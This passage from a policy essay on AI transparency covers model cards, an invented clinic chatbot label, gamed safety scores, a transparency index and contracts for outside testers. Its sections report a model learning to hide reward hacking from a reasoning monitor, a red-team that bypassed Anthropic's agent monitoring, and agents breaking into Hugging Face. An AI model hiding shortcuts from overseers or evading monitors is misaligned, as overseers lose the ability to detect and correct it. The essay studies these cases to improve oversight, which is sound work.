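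The laws in California and New York have a different weakness, which is that they give large developers a reason to promise less. Developers write their own risk frameworks, and the state can fine them for breaking them. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so outsiders can at least see when it weakens a promise. The fines may also be too small to deter the largest companies. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be the equivalent of $600 million in the EU, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

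Developers also worry that disclosure will expose them to lawsuits. Redactions and confidential filings can deal with much of the risk from attackers and rivals, but not with this legal risk. One stated purpose of the EU's training-data summary is to help copyright holders enforce their rights. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one copyright case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion. A company that fears a similar claim has a strong motive to describe its data sources as trade secrets.

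It would be unfair if a developer that described its data fully attracted lawsuits while a vaguer one escaped them, but the remedy is to require the same detail from everyone rather than to require less. Developers also seem able to disclose a lot without ruining their business. IBM scored 95 out of 100 in Wan and colleagues' index, though it sells mainly to other businesses, which may care more about documentation than consumers do.

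## Writing the model documentation and the label

Developers have to write documentation so that readers can find the facts they need and act on them. Researchers have worked on the format since 2018, when Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed "datasheets for datasets". They took the idea from electronics, where a component comes with a sheet describing the conditions it can work in. A datasheet for a dataset explains who collected the data, how and why, and which uses to avoid.

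In 2019, Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and colleagues proposed "model cards" for trained models. A card would be a page or two long and give the model's intended uses and its test results for different groups of people, since a good overall score can hide poor results for one group. "System cards", such as the one OpenAI published with GPT-4 in 2023, also describe the safeguards around a model.

These documents have become much longer. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, and its assessment of whether the model cheats begins on page 92. Most of the invented clinic's patients would probably not read that far. Singapore's 2024 "food label" proposal returns to a short format, with the same headings for every model.

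For years, developers could also publish late or not at all. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, although the company had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations. Google later published a card, which an AI governance expert called "meager", according to Fortune. OpenAI issued no safety report for GPT-4.1 because the company did not consider it a "frontier model". California now requires a short report for the models trained with the most computing power.

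### Singapore's seven fields

The AI Verify Foundation and IMDA suggest seven fields for a standard disclosure. A developer can easily fill in any of them with something true but useless. The examples of useful entries below are invented.

For *data used*, they want an overview of the sources and of how the developer processed them. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* mentions "safety filtering in-line with Google's commitment to advancing AI safely and responsibly", but a reader can't tell from this what Google removed. A developer could instead write, "We collected web pages until 31 March 2026 and removed those selling prescription drugs illegally." The clinic's software firm would then know that the model could not have learned about a dose that changed in June, so the chatbot would need the current leaflet.

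*Training infrastructure* covers the computers used for training and, where possible, their environmental impact. The name of a chip is little help. A developer could instead write, "Training took 3 × 10²⁶ calculations and 150 gigawatt-hours of electricity." The first figure would at least show a regulator that the model is above California's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, and the second would let a buyer compare energy use, though neither would be useful to a patient.

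"Strong performance on industry benchmarks" is a typical uninformative entry for *evaluation results*. Suppose the developer instead wrote that the model answered 478 of 500 medicine questions correctly in English and 412 of 500 in Spanish. A clinic with many Spanish-speaking patients could then restrict the chatbot to English or pay to improve its Spanish.

Under *safeguards*, "robust, multi-layered protections" could describe almost anything. "Our filter checks typed messages for requests about self-harm, but does not read text inside pictures" gives the software firm a reason to block picture uploads. The second half also hints to attackers how to get around the filter, so the model developer might share it only with customers.

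The warning "may make mistakes" under *risks and limits* cannot help anyone choose between two models, because it is true of every model. A better entry would be, "In 14 of 100 test conversations, the model ignored an allergy that the user had mentioned 30 messages earlier." With that information, the firm could make the chatbot ask about allergies again before it answers a question about medicines.

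An *intended use* entry such as "helping with a wide range of tasks" rules nothing out. But a developer can also rule out too much. If its small print excludes all medical uses while its advertisements show a doctor using the product, the entry protects the developer more than the patient. The developer could set a clear limit by writing, "Use it to find facts in documents you supply. We have not tested it for deciding who needs emergency care."

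Under *User data protection*, developers often write only "We take your privacy seriously." A patient deciding whether to mention a diagnosis needs to know who can read the message, how long the company keeps it and whether anyone will train a model on it.

The list has no separate field for the version, the date, who ran the tests or where to complain. The clinic should add all four.

### The clinic chatbot's label

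The results below come from the clinic's earlier tests, and the other details are also invented. The order puts what patients need first.

| Field | Clinic chatbot, version 2.1 |
|---|---|
| About this label | Written on 16 November 2026. Our staff and our software firm ran the tests. No outside tester has checked them. Report a wrong answer to reception. |
| Intended use | Finding appointment times and opening hours, and looking up medicine leaflets. The chatbot cannot book appointments, see your records, diagnose you or judge an emergency. In an emergency, call an ambulance. |
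| Risks and limits | It can give a wrong answer that sounds right. **We have not tested children's medicines, languages other than English, long conversations, or whether it gives the same answer twice.** Ask a pharmacist about any dose for a child. |
| Evaluation results: doses | 296 of 300 answers were correct. The chatbot declined the other four questions and gave no wrong doses. A test of this size cannot rule out a wrong dose in up to 1 in 100 answers. |
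| Evaluation results: other topics | 88 of 100 answers were correct (likely range 80% to 93%). The mistakes were about appointments and opening hours. |
| Evaluation results: overall | 384 of 400 answers were correct, or 96% (likely range 93.6% to 97.5%). Our pass mark was 95%, so the true figure could be below it. |
| Evaluation results: misuse | It declined 291 of 300 requests for help misusing medicines. It also wrongly declined 6 of 100 ordinary questions about medicines. |
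| Safeguards | The chatbot looks up answers in our leaflets. A filter blocks many requests for help misusing medicines, and sometimes blocks innocent questions. |
| User data protection | We keep messages for 30 days to investigate mistakes. Our staff and software firm can read them. Nobody trains a model on them. Please leave out your name. |
| Data used | Our timetable, updated daily, and 60 medicine leaflets, last checked on 2 November 2026. The underlying model learned from web pages and other text. Its developer publishes a summary. |
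| Training infrastructure | Another company trained the model. It has not published its energy use. |

The list of untested cases is probably the most useful entry, and the one a marketing department would most want to shorten. But warning people about a gap is worse than fixing it, because a parent with a feverish child at three in the morning may type a question without reading any label. Until the clinic has tested the chatbot on questions about children's medicines, the chatbot should send them all to a pharmacist. The label could then list that rule as a safeguard.

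Patients might take the sentence about wrong doses to mean that one dose in every 100 is wrong, when the clinic found none but can't rule out a rate that high. The clinic could show the label to a few patients and ask them to explain the sentence in their own words.

The software firm needs more than this label. Its model documentation should include the exact model version, system instructions, filter settings, test questions, replies and marks. A reference number or link beside each result would let an auditor find the supporting records.

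### How the same chatbot could be "99% safe"

The clinic could have replaced most of the label with "99% safe" and backed the claim with the same tests. It asked 800 questions: the 400 in its main test, 300 requests for help misusing medicines, and 100 ordinary questions about medicines. Suppose it counted a reply as unsafe only if the reply contained a wrong dose or help with misuse, and no reply to the ordinary questions contained either. Nine replies would then be unsafe, giving a score of 791 out of 800, or 98.9%.

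The arithmetic is right, but the 12 wrong answers about appointments and opening hours and the ten questions that the chatbot needlessly declined would all count as safe. All nine unsafe replies came from the 300 misuse requests, where the failure rate was 3%. A rival that sold the same chatbot but counted only those requests would have to advertise it as 97% safe. A buyer comparing the two labels would pick the 99% one, even though the products are identical.

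The clinic could improve its score without changing the chatbot. If it added 1,000 questions about parking and got harmless replies to all of them, the score would rise to 99.5%.

Patients might also mistake 99% for the chance of getting a correct answer. "It helped with 9 of 300 requests to misuse medicines" is less attractive, but a reader can see what went wrong and how often.

### Google's training mistake

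Good documentation should also cover mistakes made during training, even ones outsiders would never have noticed. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and during training they are scored on the result. A model may learn "reward hacking", or getting a good score without properly doing the task. For example, it might change a program's tests so that a faulty program passes. Penalising the shortcut should discourage this. But if developers also penalise reasoning that mentions it, the model can avoid part of the penalty by taking the shortcut without mentioning it.

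*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong, quotes figures from Google's safety report. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took silently rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone who monitored only the reasoning could have wrongly thought that the problem was shrinking.

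Google compared this with a similar run after it had hidden the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is evidence that the penalty caused the drop. Google gives the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

This disclosure is useful because it gives the size of the effect, a comparison and a lesson that other developers can apply. The run was small and not part of any production model, so it does not show that Gemini 4 Argon hides its shortcuts. That also made the mistake easier to admit, so a better test of a company's candour would be whether it disclosed a similar mistake in a model it was already selling.

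On a label, the section on risks and limits would say that the model can cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning. Readers need to know this as well as the more reassuring statement, under safeguards, that "we monitor the model's reasoning for signs of cheating."

### How far the comparison with food goes

The salt in soup is easy to check in a laboratory and has an agreed unit, grams per 100 grams, so a shopper can compare two tins. Generative AI has no such unit for safety, and even accuracy depends on how the tester measures it. When government teams from Singapore and the United States first gave the same model the same school mathematics questions, they measured its accuracy at 89.9% and 96.4%.

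An ingredients list is easier to act on when people know what the ingredients do. Someone with a peanut allergy can put a tin of soup back after reading "contains peanuts", but a patient who reads that a chatbot's model learned from web pages still can't tell whether it will get a dose right. Unlike the soup, which is the same whoever opens the tin, a chatbot's reply also depends on what the patient types and can change when the patient asks again.

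The leaflet in a box of medicine may be a better comparison. It lists what the medicine is for, who should not take it and how common the side effects are. The clinic's label gives similar information about the chatbot. But a regulator normally reviews the evidence for a medicine before it goes on sale. Nobody outside the clinic has reviewed the evidence for the chatbot, so readers could trust an official-looking label more than they should.

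A May 2026 report, described in Tech Edition's *Resaro and Partnership on AI push for practical AI quality assurance*, argues that AI has no independent, standard measures like the crash-test ratings, fuel consumption and boot space that car buyers can look up. It also argues that suppliers' benchmark scores do not reliably predict how a product will perform in use. Resaro sells AI testing, so it would benefit from such measures, but the institutes' experience suggests that the argument has merit.

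Some parts of a label could be standardized now because they already have units. Developers can give a test date, list the languages they tested, count wrong answers and state how many days they keep messages. Agreeing on these would be much easier than agreeing on one number for safety, and would by itself help a buyer compare two chatbots.

### Grades, and who should set them

Grades would be quicker to read than the clinic's label. Resaro and Partnership on AI propose rating several qualities that matter in a particular use, each on a five-level scale, instead of giving a single pass or fail. Separate grades are better than one overall grade, which could let excellent answers about parking make up for wrong answers about medicines.

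Grades still make small differences look large. If an A required 95%, a chatbot whose true rate was exactly 95% would, by luck, get an A in roughly half of 400-question tests and a B in the rest. Grading by the lower end of the interval would be stricter, but it would favour companies that can afford bigger tests.

Someone also has to set the boundaries between grades. Developers would be tempted to set them just below their own scores, and a testing firm might set them generously to please its customers. The AI Verify Foundation and IMDA suggest that the industry could agree on a baseline for what every developer must disclose, or that governments and third parties could help set it. Grade boundaries need to be set more independently than that. A health regulator advised by pharmacists should set the boundary for wrong doses, because it answers to the public and knows what harm a wrong dose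 does. A general AI body could set rules for details such as reporting dates and versions.

Singapore already has a graded label that avoids part of the problem. Since 2020, its Cyber Security Agency has run a scheme that gives smart devices such as home cameras one of four levels. The lowest covers basics such as unique default passwords and software updates, and the second adds requirements for secure design. At the third level, an approved laboratory examines the device's software, and at the fourth, the laboratory also tries to break into the device.

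The upper levels therefore show buyers how thoroughly an independent party has examined a product. An AI label could show the same thing before anyone agrees on a unit for safety. The clinic's chatbot would get a low level, however good its score, because only the clinic's staff and the supplier had tested it. Buyers might mistakenly take a high level to mean that a product is safe, when it means that a laboratory examined the product thoroughly and that it met the scheme's requirements.

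### What happened to Apple's labels

App stores have tried the food-label idea on a large scale. Apple has required privacy labels for apps since December 2020, and Google followed in 2022. A developer fills in a standard form about the data its app collects, and the store shows the result on the app's download page. An app's data collection is simpler to label than an AI model's behaviour, so the problems with privacy labels are a warning for AI labels.

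Earlier experiments gave good reason to expect privacy labels to work. *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* (Lin, Birrell and colleagues, 2023) cites studies by Kelley and colleagues in which people found facts faster and more accurately on a standard label than in an ordinary privacy policy. When people chose between similar apps, a label also made them somewhat more likely to pick the more private one.

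Lin and colleagues then interviewed 12 iPhone users and 12 Android users in August 2022, for about an hour each, while the participants explored the real labels of three apps. Only six of the 24 remembered seeing such a label before. When asked where they would look for information about an app's use of data, two mentioned the labels. After the interview, 23 said they would look at labels in future, but they may not do what they told a researcher they would.

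Most of the Android users missed important details because they had to tap a line to see them. Android's label was clearer about absences, since it stated when an app shared no data, while Apple's omitted the whole category. This is a reason for the clinic to write "not tested" visibly instead of leaving a gap or putting it behind a link. The sample was small and better educated than the American population, so other readers may well do worse.

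Trust was low too. Of the 24 people, 18 did not believe that the labels were completely accurate, and eight wrongly thought that Apple or Google had written them. The doubts about accuracy had some basis, since one of the three apps, Tumblr, reported on its iPhone label that it used people's location to track them but did not list location on its Android label.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Lalaine*, ran 5,102 iPhone apps and compared the data each one sent with its Apple label. They found that 3,423 labels, or 67%, broke Apple's rules, mostly by leaving out data or the reasons for collecting it. Apple says it has not verified what developers write in them.

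Xiao and colleagues selected apps partly for their use of sensitive data or for conflicts between their labels and privacy policies, so the 67% isn't an estimate for all apps. Lin and colleagues cite another test, by Koch and colleagues, in which 16% of 1,687 apps sent undeclared data. The two tests used differently chosen apps and looked for different errors, so the true rate is uncertain, but even 16% would be high for a label that people are supposed to rely on.

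Many errors seem to have been honest, because developers build apps with other companies' code and may not know what data it collects. Xiao and colleagues examined 18 guides that these companies had written to help developers fill in their labels, and found 14 of them wrong, incomplete or vague. One company's code collected precise locations from 76 apps, but the company did not tell developers in its guide to declare this. The clinic's software firm has the same problem with the model it builds on.

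Honest disclosure may also reduce demand for a developer's product. *App Privacy Label Disclosure and Demand*, a 2022 paper on popular iPhone apps, reports that demand fell when a label revealed that an app collected more sensitive data, and that developers who collected more intrusive data timed their app updates strategically. *Honesty is the Best Policy*, a 2023 paper on the labels' accuracy, cites a 66-week analysis that found likely under-reporting among developers who had to add a label to release an update.

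If candour drives customers away and nobody checks the label, a developer can benefit from leaving things out. Regular spot checks, with published corrections, would probably improve the clinic's label more than a better design would.

### Whether AI labels change trust

There is less research on AI documentation. In 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a repository of AI software. Developers usually filled in the section on training, but often left out limitations, test results and environmental impact. The team then wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor cards or none, and weekly downloads rose moderately. The new cards may have made the models easier to use, but downloads don't show whether anyone understood the models' limits.

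In 2023, Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues tested certification labels, which tell users that an AI system has passed an audit. They interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 more about low-stakes and high-stakes situations. The label made people more willing to trust and use the AI, especially when the stakes were high. Interviewees felt that the label could ease worries about privacy more than worries about how well the system worked. That is a problem for the clinic, whose patients most need to know about wrong doses.

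Surveys of the public suggest the same. In 2023, Nicole Gillespie and colleagues reported that three quarters of the more than 17,000 people they surveyed in 17 countries said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if it had safeguards such as accuracy monitoring, independent ethical review or certification. However, people were predicting their own reactions, and only some of these safeguards involved independent checking.

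Studies of labels on AI-made pictures and articles test whether people believe or share content once they know that AI made it. The clinic can learn very little from them about whether patients will understand a chatbot's limits.

Higher trust is also the wrong measure of a label's success if the label would raise trust in a bad product too. The clinic could test this in a small experiment, showing half the patients its real label, which reports no wrong doses in 300 answers, and the other half the same label with three wrong doses. It would then ask everyone whether they would use the chatbot to check a dose, and whether they would ask it about a child's cough syrup. If both groups were equally willing to check a dose, or many people in either group would ask about the syrup, the clinic should rewrite the label.

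## Measuring how much developers disclose

It would be hard for the clinic's software firm to choose a model by comparing developers' documentation, because the documents differ in length and headings, and some developers never publish one. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have done much of this reading for their Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 for how much they disclose about their main model. ("Foundation model" is another name for a general-purpose model.) The index was first published in 2023, and the latest edition, by Wan and colleagues, came out in December 2025.

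### How a company earns a point

The index has 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover what went into the model, such as data, computing power and labour. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, risks and release, and 36 cover what happens afterwards, such as who uses the model and how the company handles misuse. Because every indicator counts equally, a company gets as much credit for publishing its organisation chart as its risk test results.

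In 2025 the researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to answer all 100 questions in writing. For six others, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the researchers filled in the answers from public information, with help from an AI agent. The agent found useful material that people had overlooked for about 13 questions per company, and missed material that people had found for about eight. It also returned passages that only looked relevant, so a person had to check its work.

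Two researchers scored each answer separately. They agreed 89% of the time and resolved their disagreements by discussion. Each company then saw its draft scores and could dispute them, clarify an answer or disclose something new. Scores rose by almost ten points on average at this stage, which gives an advantage to companies that reply.

Indicator 46, for example, is about contamination. A company earns the point if, for every ability test it reports, it states how much of the test appeared in the training data and how it measured this. The *Google Transparency Report*, published by Stanford CRFM, the centre that runs the index, contains Google's answers about Gemini 2.5 Pro and the researchers' marks. Google described three ways of removing test questions from the training data: matching strings of words, comparing meanings and using a model to spot copies. It didn't disclose the amount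 of overlap, so it scored 0. The researchers' example of a good answer includes an overlap of 1.6% for a coding test.

The mark of 0 seems right, because a buyer needs to know the amount to decide how far to trust a benchmark score. Still, Google's answer was more useful than no answer, which would also have scored 0. A company can also earn a point without giving a number, for instance by explaining that its computing supplier hasn't given it figures on energy use.

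### The 2025 scores

| Company | Sells mainly to | Who wrote the 2025 answers | 2024 score | 2025 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Businesses | Company | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | Businesses | Company | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Businesses | Company | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | Both | Researchers | 51 | 46 |
| Google | Both | Company | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | Businesses | Company | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | Both | Company | 49 | 35 |
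| DeepSeek | Both | Researchers | Not scored | 32 |
| Meta | Consumers | Company | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | Both | Researchers | Not scored | 26 |
| Mistral | Both | Researchers | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | Consumers | Researchers | Not scored | 14 |
| xAI | Both | Researchers | Not scored | 14 |

IBM's 95 is the highest score in the index's history. IBM estimates that its model cost about $10 million to build, so the company may have had less to lose by describing its model than the makers of the largest models did. Wan and colleagues found that the developers believed to use the most computing power were also the most secretive about how much they used.

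The 13 companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, such as its size and mix of languages, earning 15% of the available points on average. They earned 25% for data on how people use their models, 26% for computing power and 29% for the models' impact. Ten of them disclosed none of the main facts about energy, carbon or water. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data, and no company gave detailed figures for how much people used its main model.

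The clinic would care more about the results of safety tests. Twelve of the 13 companies published results of ability tests, but only four published adequate results of risk tests, and three measured how well their safeguards worked. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies disclose less about risk because good ability scores help sell a model, while bad risk results could help someone sue.

The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, compared with 29 for the other nine. Business customers may ask harder questions because they take on some of a model's risks when they build on it. All four companies also wrote their own answers, which tends to raise scores, but this can't explain the whole gap because the three other companies that did so averaged 36. The pattern depends on just three companies, since Amazon scored lower than Google and Anthropic.

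### Whether disclosure really declined

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the researchers' own summary, reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The unrounded scores are 57.9 and 40.7, a drop of about 17 points. But the researchers also changed which companies they scored and which questions they used between the two years.

The five 2024 participants missing from the 2025 edition, including Microsoft, had averaged 63. The four newcomers averaged less than 22, and none had written its own answers. The average for the nine companies scored in both years fell from 55 to 49. The change in participants therefore accounts for about 11 points of the 17-point fall in the overall average, and the other six could reflect a change in conduct.

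Even those six points are hard to interpret. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were adapted from old ones, and nine were unchanged. The researchers deliberately made some of them stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point for loosely describing what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. A company could therefore publish the same information in both years and lose points. Anthropic and Mistral also stopped writing their own answers. Without those two, the average fell by less than two points, from 56 to 54.

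A change of method had also raised the 2024 average. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) asked companies to submit answers, whereas the 2023 index had relied on public information. The average rose from 37 to 58, and 14 of the 58 points came from information that companies had not published before. Readers benefited from the new information, but a company could stop providing it when it released its next model.

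Individual answers are better evidence of a decline in disclosure. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 but left it out in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming Microsoft Azure as its computing supplier. Meta had disclosed that it used 16,000 chips, but for its newer model it gave only the chip type and total hours of use. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit answers also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

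Several important companies did become more secretive, then, while IBM and Writer became much more open. The 17-point drop exaggerates the overall decline.

### Late and missing documents

Anyone can notice when a document is missing or late. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was late. According to Stanford HAI, the technical report was also late, and the delays led British lawmakers to question whether Google was keeping its public commitments.

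Meta released no technical report for Llama 4. Its Llama 2 report listed the kinds of harmful answers the company considered, including help with crime and unqualified medical advice. Wan and colleagues found no equivalent list for Llama 4. Meta did publish a model card with some useful facts, such as an estimate of the carbon emissions from training.

Google eventually published a technical report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two older models, and drew on it for its answers to the index. The report helped later readers, but customers who had already adopted the model did so without it. Meta still had no technical report for Llama 4 when the researchers published the index in December 2025.

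### The Hiroshima Process reports

In 2023, the G7 countries agreed through the Hiroshima AI Process on a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The OECD, an intergovernmental body made up mostly of wealthy countries, turned the code into a common questionnaire and publishes the answers online without scoring them. Nineteen organisations reported in the first round, in 2025. The questions cover how an organisation identifies and manages risks, what it publishes, how it handles incidents, how it marks AI-made content and what safety research it supports.

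A common form lets readers compare two companies' answers and see, for example, that one describes its outside testing while the other states only principles. If a company reports again, readers can also see what it changed or dropped.

The answers are less useful for choosing a model. They mostly describe the organisation, so the clinic's software firm can't learn from them how a particular version handles questions about medicines. Two companies can both report that they do red teaming, even if one spent an afternoon on it and the other six months. Secretive companies can also decline to take part, so the 19 volunteers are probably more open than the industry as a whole.

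Companies can also learn what to write from a common form. In 2025 the index's researchers gave companies a sample answer for each indicator, and almost all of IBM's answers followed the format of the samples. This made the answers easier to compare, but it may also make it harder to tell thorough answers from those written only to meet the requirement.

### Counting statements that nobody has checked

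The main objection to the index is that a company can earn points for statements that aren't true. If Google had written that 3% of every test appeared in its training data and explained how it measured this, it would have earned the point for indicator 46. The researchers could not have checked the figure because they had no access to the data.

The problem is worst for the 34 indicators about what went into a model. For 59% of them, only companies that wrote their own answers earned the point, so outsiders would probably struggle to find much of this information, let alone check it. IBM earned all 34 points.

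Defenders of the index can reply that it measures disclosure, and that an auditor can at least check a specific figure such as 3%. Companies also see the final version of their answers before publication, which makes the answers harder to disown later. The researchers publish their reasons for each score, so others can challenge it. That matters because the Stanford centre has partnerships with Google and IBM, though the researchers say these did not affect the results.

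This is a good defence of the index as a measure of openness, but the score is a poor way to choose a supplier. IBM's score of 95 means it gave 95 sufficient answers. A company could earn points by disclosing bad practices, and a secretive company might have a safer model.

### How to read a developer's documentation

The clinic's software firm will learn more from a model's documentation than from its developer's score. It could read the documentation like this:

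1. Before opening the document, list the five or six facts that the decision depends on, such as the model's accuracy on medicine questions in Spanish and how long the provider keeps messages. Otherwise it is easy to get absorbed in whatever the developer chose to write about.
2. Check that the document covers the exact version on sale, and compare its date with the release date.
3. Look for each fact on the list and mark it as given, vague or missing. In its answers to Stanford CRFM, Google described apparent safety failures as "overwhelmingly either a) false positives or b) not egregious". That is vague, because it doesn't include how many failures Google reviewed or what it considers egregious.
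4. For each number, find out what the tester counted, out of how many, who ran the test and which safeguards were on. Check that the number is the same throughout the document, since even careful authors make slips. Wan and colleagues give Meta's score as 31 in most places but 28 in one.
5. Compare the document with the one for the developer's previous model. If a figure has disappeared, ask why.
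6. Separate the claims that the firm can test from those it has to take on trust. It could put 100 medicine questions to the model in Spanish within a day or two, but it would need an auditor to check a claim about training data.
7. Ask the developer for any listed fact that is still vague or missing. If the developer won't provide it, choose another model or design the chatbot so that the fact no longer matters, for example by offering it only in English.

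## Hiring outside testers and judging their competence

According to the clinic's label, no outside tester has checked its results. Suppose the clinic wants an outside test before it renews its contract, and the software firm agrees to pay a testing company to do it. The firm wants a good result and can steer the test towards one without lying.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares this arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and a bank that missed the top rating at one agency could try another. Kalkar and colleagues want a law that makes AI companies pay into a common fund, with an independent administrator choosing the tester. Until such a system exists, the clinic could choose the tester itself and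 have the firm pay. The fee should be the same whatever the result, and the tester should not also sell the firm repairs for the faults it finds.

### The terms of a test

The two sides first choose what question the test should answer. If the firm asked the tester to rerun the clinic's own 400 questions, the tester would probably confirm the 96% and never ask about children's syrup. The firm could also put off the test until it expected to pass. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) warns of this risk when developers decide case by case whether to invite reviewers. The contract should therefore name the events that trigger a test, such as a change of the underlying model. It should also require a written plan before testing starts, covering the version, the intended use, the people affected, the methods and the evidence needed for a conclusion.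 The clinic should approve the plan too, and the tester should record the reason for any later change.

A tester's level of access limits what it can check. A tester with only the chat window has "black-box" access, so it can find wrong answers but can't tell whether a correct answer came from the right leaflet. For a general-purpose model, "grey-box" access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. "White-box" access lets the tester examine all the model's internals and fine-tune the model.

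Too little time can damage an evaluation as much as too little access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Advai spent 137 hours, more than three weeks of one person's work, on CheckMate, a much smaller system. The contract should list the systems, documents and staff available to the tester, and guarantee a minimum number of working days, counted from when the access works. If the tester asks for more and the firm refuses, the firm should explain why in writing. Kalkar and colleagues would also accept "insufficient evidence" as a result, so that a developer gains nothing by withholding evidence.

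The firm has legitimate secrets to protect, including its filter settings. It can lend the tester a laptop, log what the tester opens and forbid copies outside the building. But a confidentiality clause that covers "all information obtained during the test" would also cover the findings, so the clause should list what is secret and exclude the findings. The firm should also promise not to sue over testing within the agreed limits, and the contract should leave any whistleblowing rights intact. The tester's questions need protection too. If they pass through the firm's servers, the firm could read them and repair only those answers, so the contract should forbid this until the tester has finished.

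Problems during a test can be accidental or deliberate, and the tester may not be able to tell which. Brundage and colleagues note that model providers may set very low request limits, update the model during a test, or switch to a weaker model without notice when the system is busy. At 20 questions an hour, asking the 3,000 questions needed to look for a one-in-1,000 error would take more than six days of nonstop testing. The contract should fix the model version and settings, guarantee a workable speed, and let the tester keep a full log. The tester should report the planned tests separately from any exploratory tests it added later.

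The firm should see the draft report, because testers make mistakes too. But it could dispute every paragraph until the contract renewal goes through. Limiting its review to, say, ten working days would prevent that, provided the firm has to give evidence for each correction and the tester has the last word. The report can include any remaining disagreement. If the firm fixes the chatbot in the meantime, the report should give the results from before and after the fix.

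The last danger is that the developer may veto publication. Charnock, Williams and colleagues consider an "exit clause" that would let a developer block the findings but require it to disclose the test's purpose and dates. They think it could persuade reluctant companies to take part. But it would also let a company withhold the findings the public most needs to see, so the clinic should refuse such a clause. Redactions need limits too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed letting developers remove commercially sensitive material, but not findings that are only unfavourable. That exception is essential, since almost any bad result is commercially sensitive. The tester should control the text and state whether the redactions affect its conclusions.

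### Three weeks inside Anthropic

A test by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, shows how much access can matter. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, changing a single software setting disguised an agent's activity so that it bypassed the monitoring entirely. A bug also left "subagents", helpers that an agent starts, unmonitored. Where activity was monitored, basic jailbreaks worked very well against the monitor.

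METR judged that some of these weaknesses would have been "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. A tester who could only send questions to the finished model would have had no way to look for them. But one person examined only a subset of one company's monitoring, so the findings are poor evidence about the rest.

METR and another research group, Redwood Research, had a harder time at OpenAI that summer, when they investigated the agents that had broken into Hugging Face. They planned two days on site but spent six there, because OpenAI agreed to extra visits after they found gaps in earlier drafts. They could not question the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI and Anthropic have since promised outside evaluators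 the kind of access an employee has.

### Singapore's pilot and Sandbox

Most applications will never get that kind of attention. The AI Verify Foundation and IMDA launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025 to find out what ordinary outside testing involves. It paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, from Singapore and eight other places. Each application had to be in use or intended for use, and a separate organisation had to test the whole application, not only the underlying model.

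Twelve of the applications were for an organisation's own staff and five were for outsiders. The applications summarised documents, extracted data, translated, wrote code and answered questions in ten industries. In twelve cases, a person was involved in the work. Deployers cared most about accuracy and robustness, compliance with the rules for their use, and harmful content.

The AI Verify Foundation reports that even deciding what to test took real effort. The pairs rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to check public-facing applications for harmful content. They also needed human experts at every stage.

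The pairs had no common standard for what to test or how. Each pair built a test around its own application, which suited the deployer, but nobody can use the results to rank the 17 products or the 16 testers. The pilot's rules also excluded checks on whether an organisation followed its own procedures. Because the deployers took part in a project meant to promote testing, their cooperation is weak evidence of how a company with something to hide would behave.

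The pilot became the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors by May 2026, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026). That total appears to include the original 17, since the latest group had 13. Some of the new cases carry higher stakes, such as a hospital chatbot that junior doctors can ask about treatment and doses, which Guardrails AI tested, and a chatbot that gives children early emotional support, which AIDX tested. Vulcan tested a company's internal chatbot in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai written in Roman letters. The clinic could ask its own tester for similar multilingual tests, since its label lists testing only in English.

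### Private testers and government institutes

The clinic can hire a private firm but not a government institute, because the institutes will usually be busy testing the most capable models. For the developers of those models, private firms and government institutes have different strengths.

| | Private testers | Government institutes |
|---|---|---|
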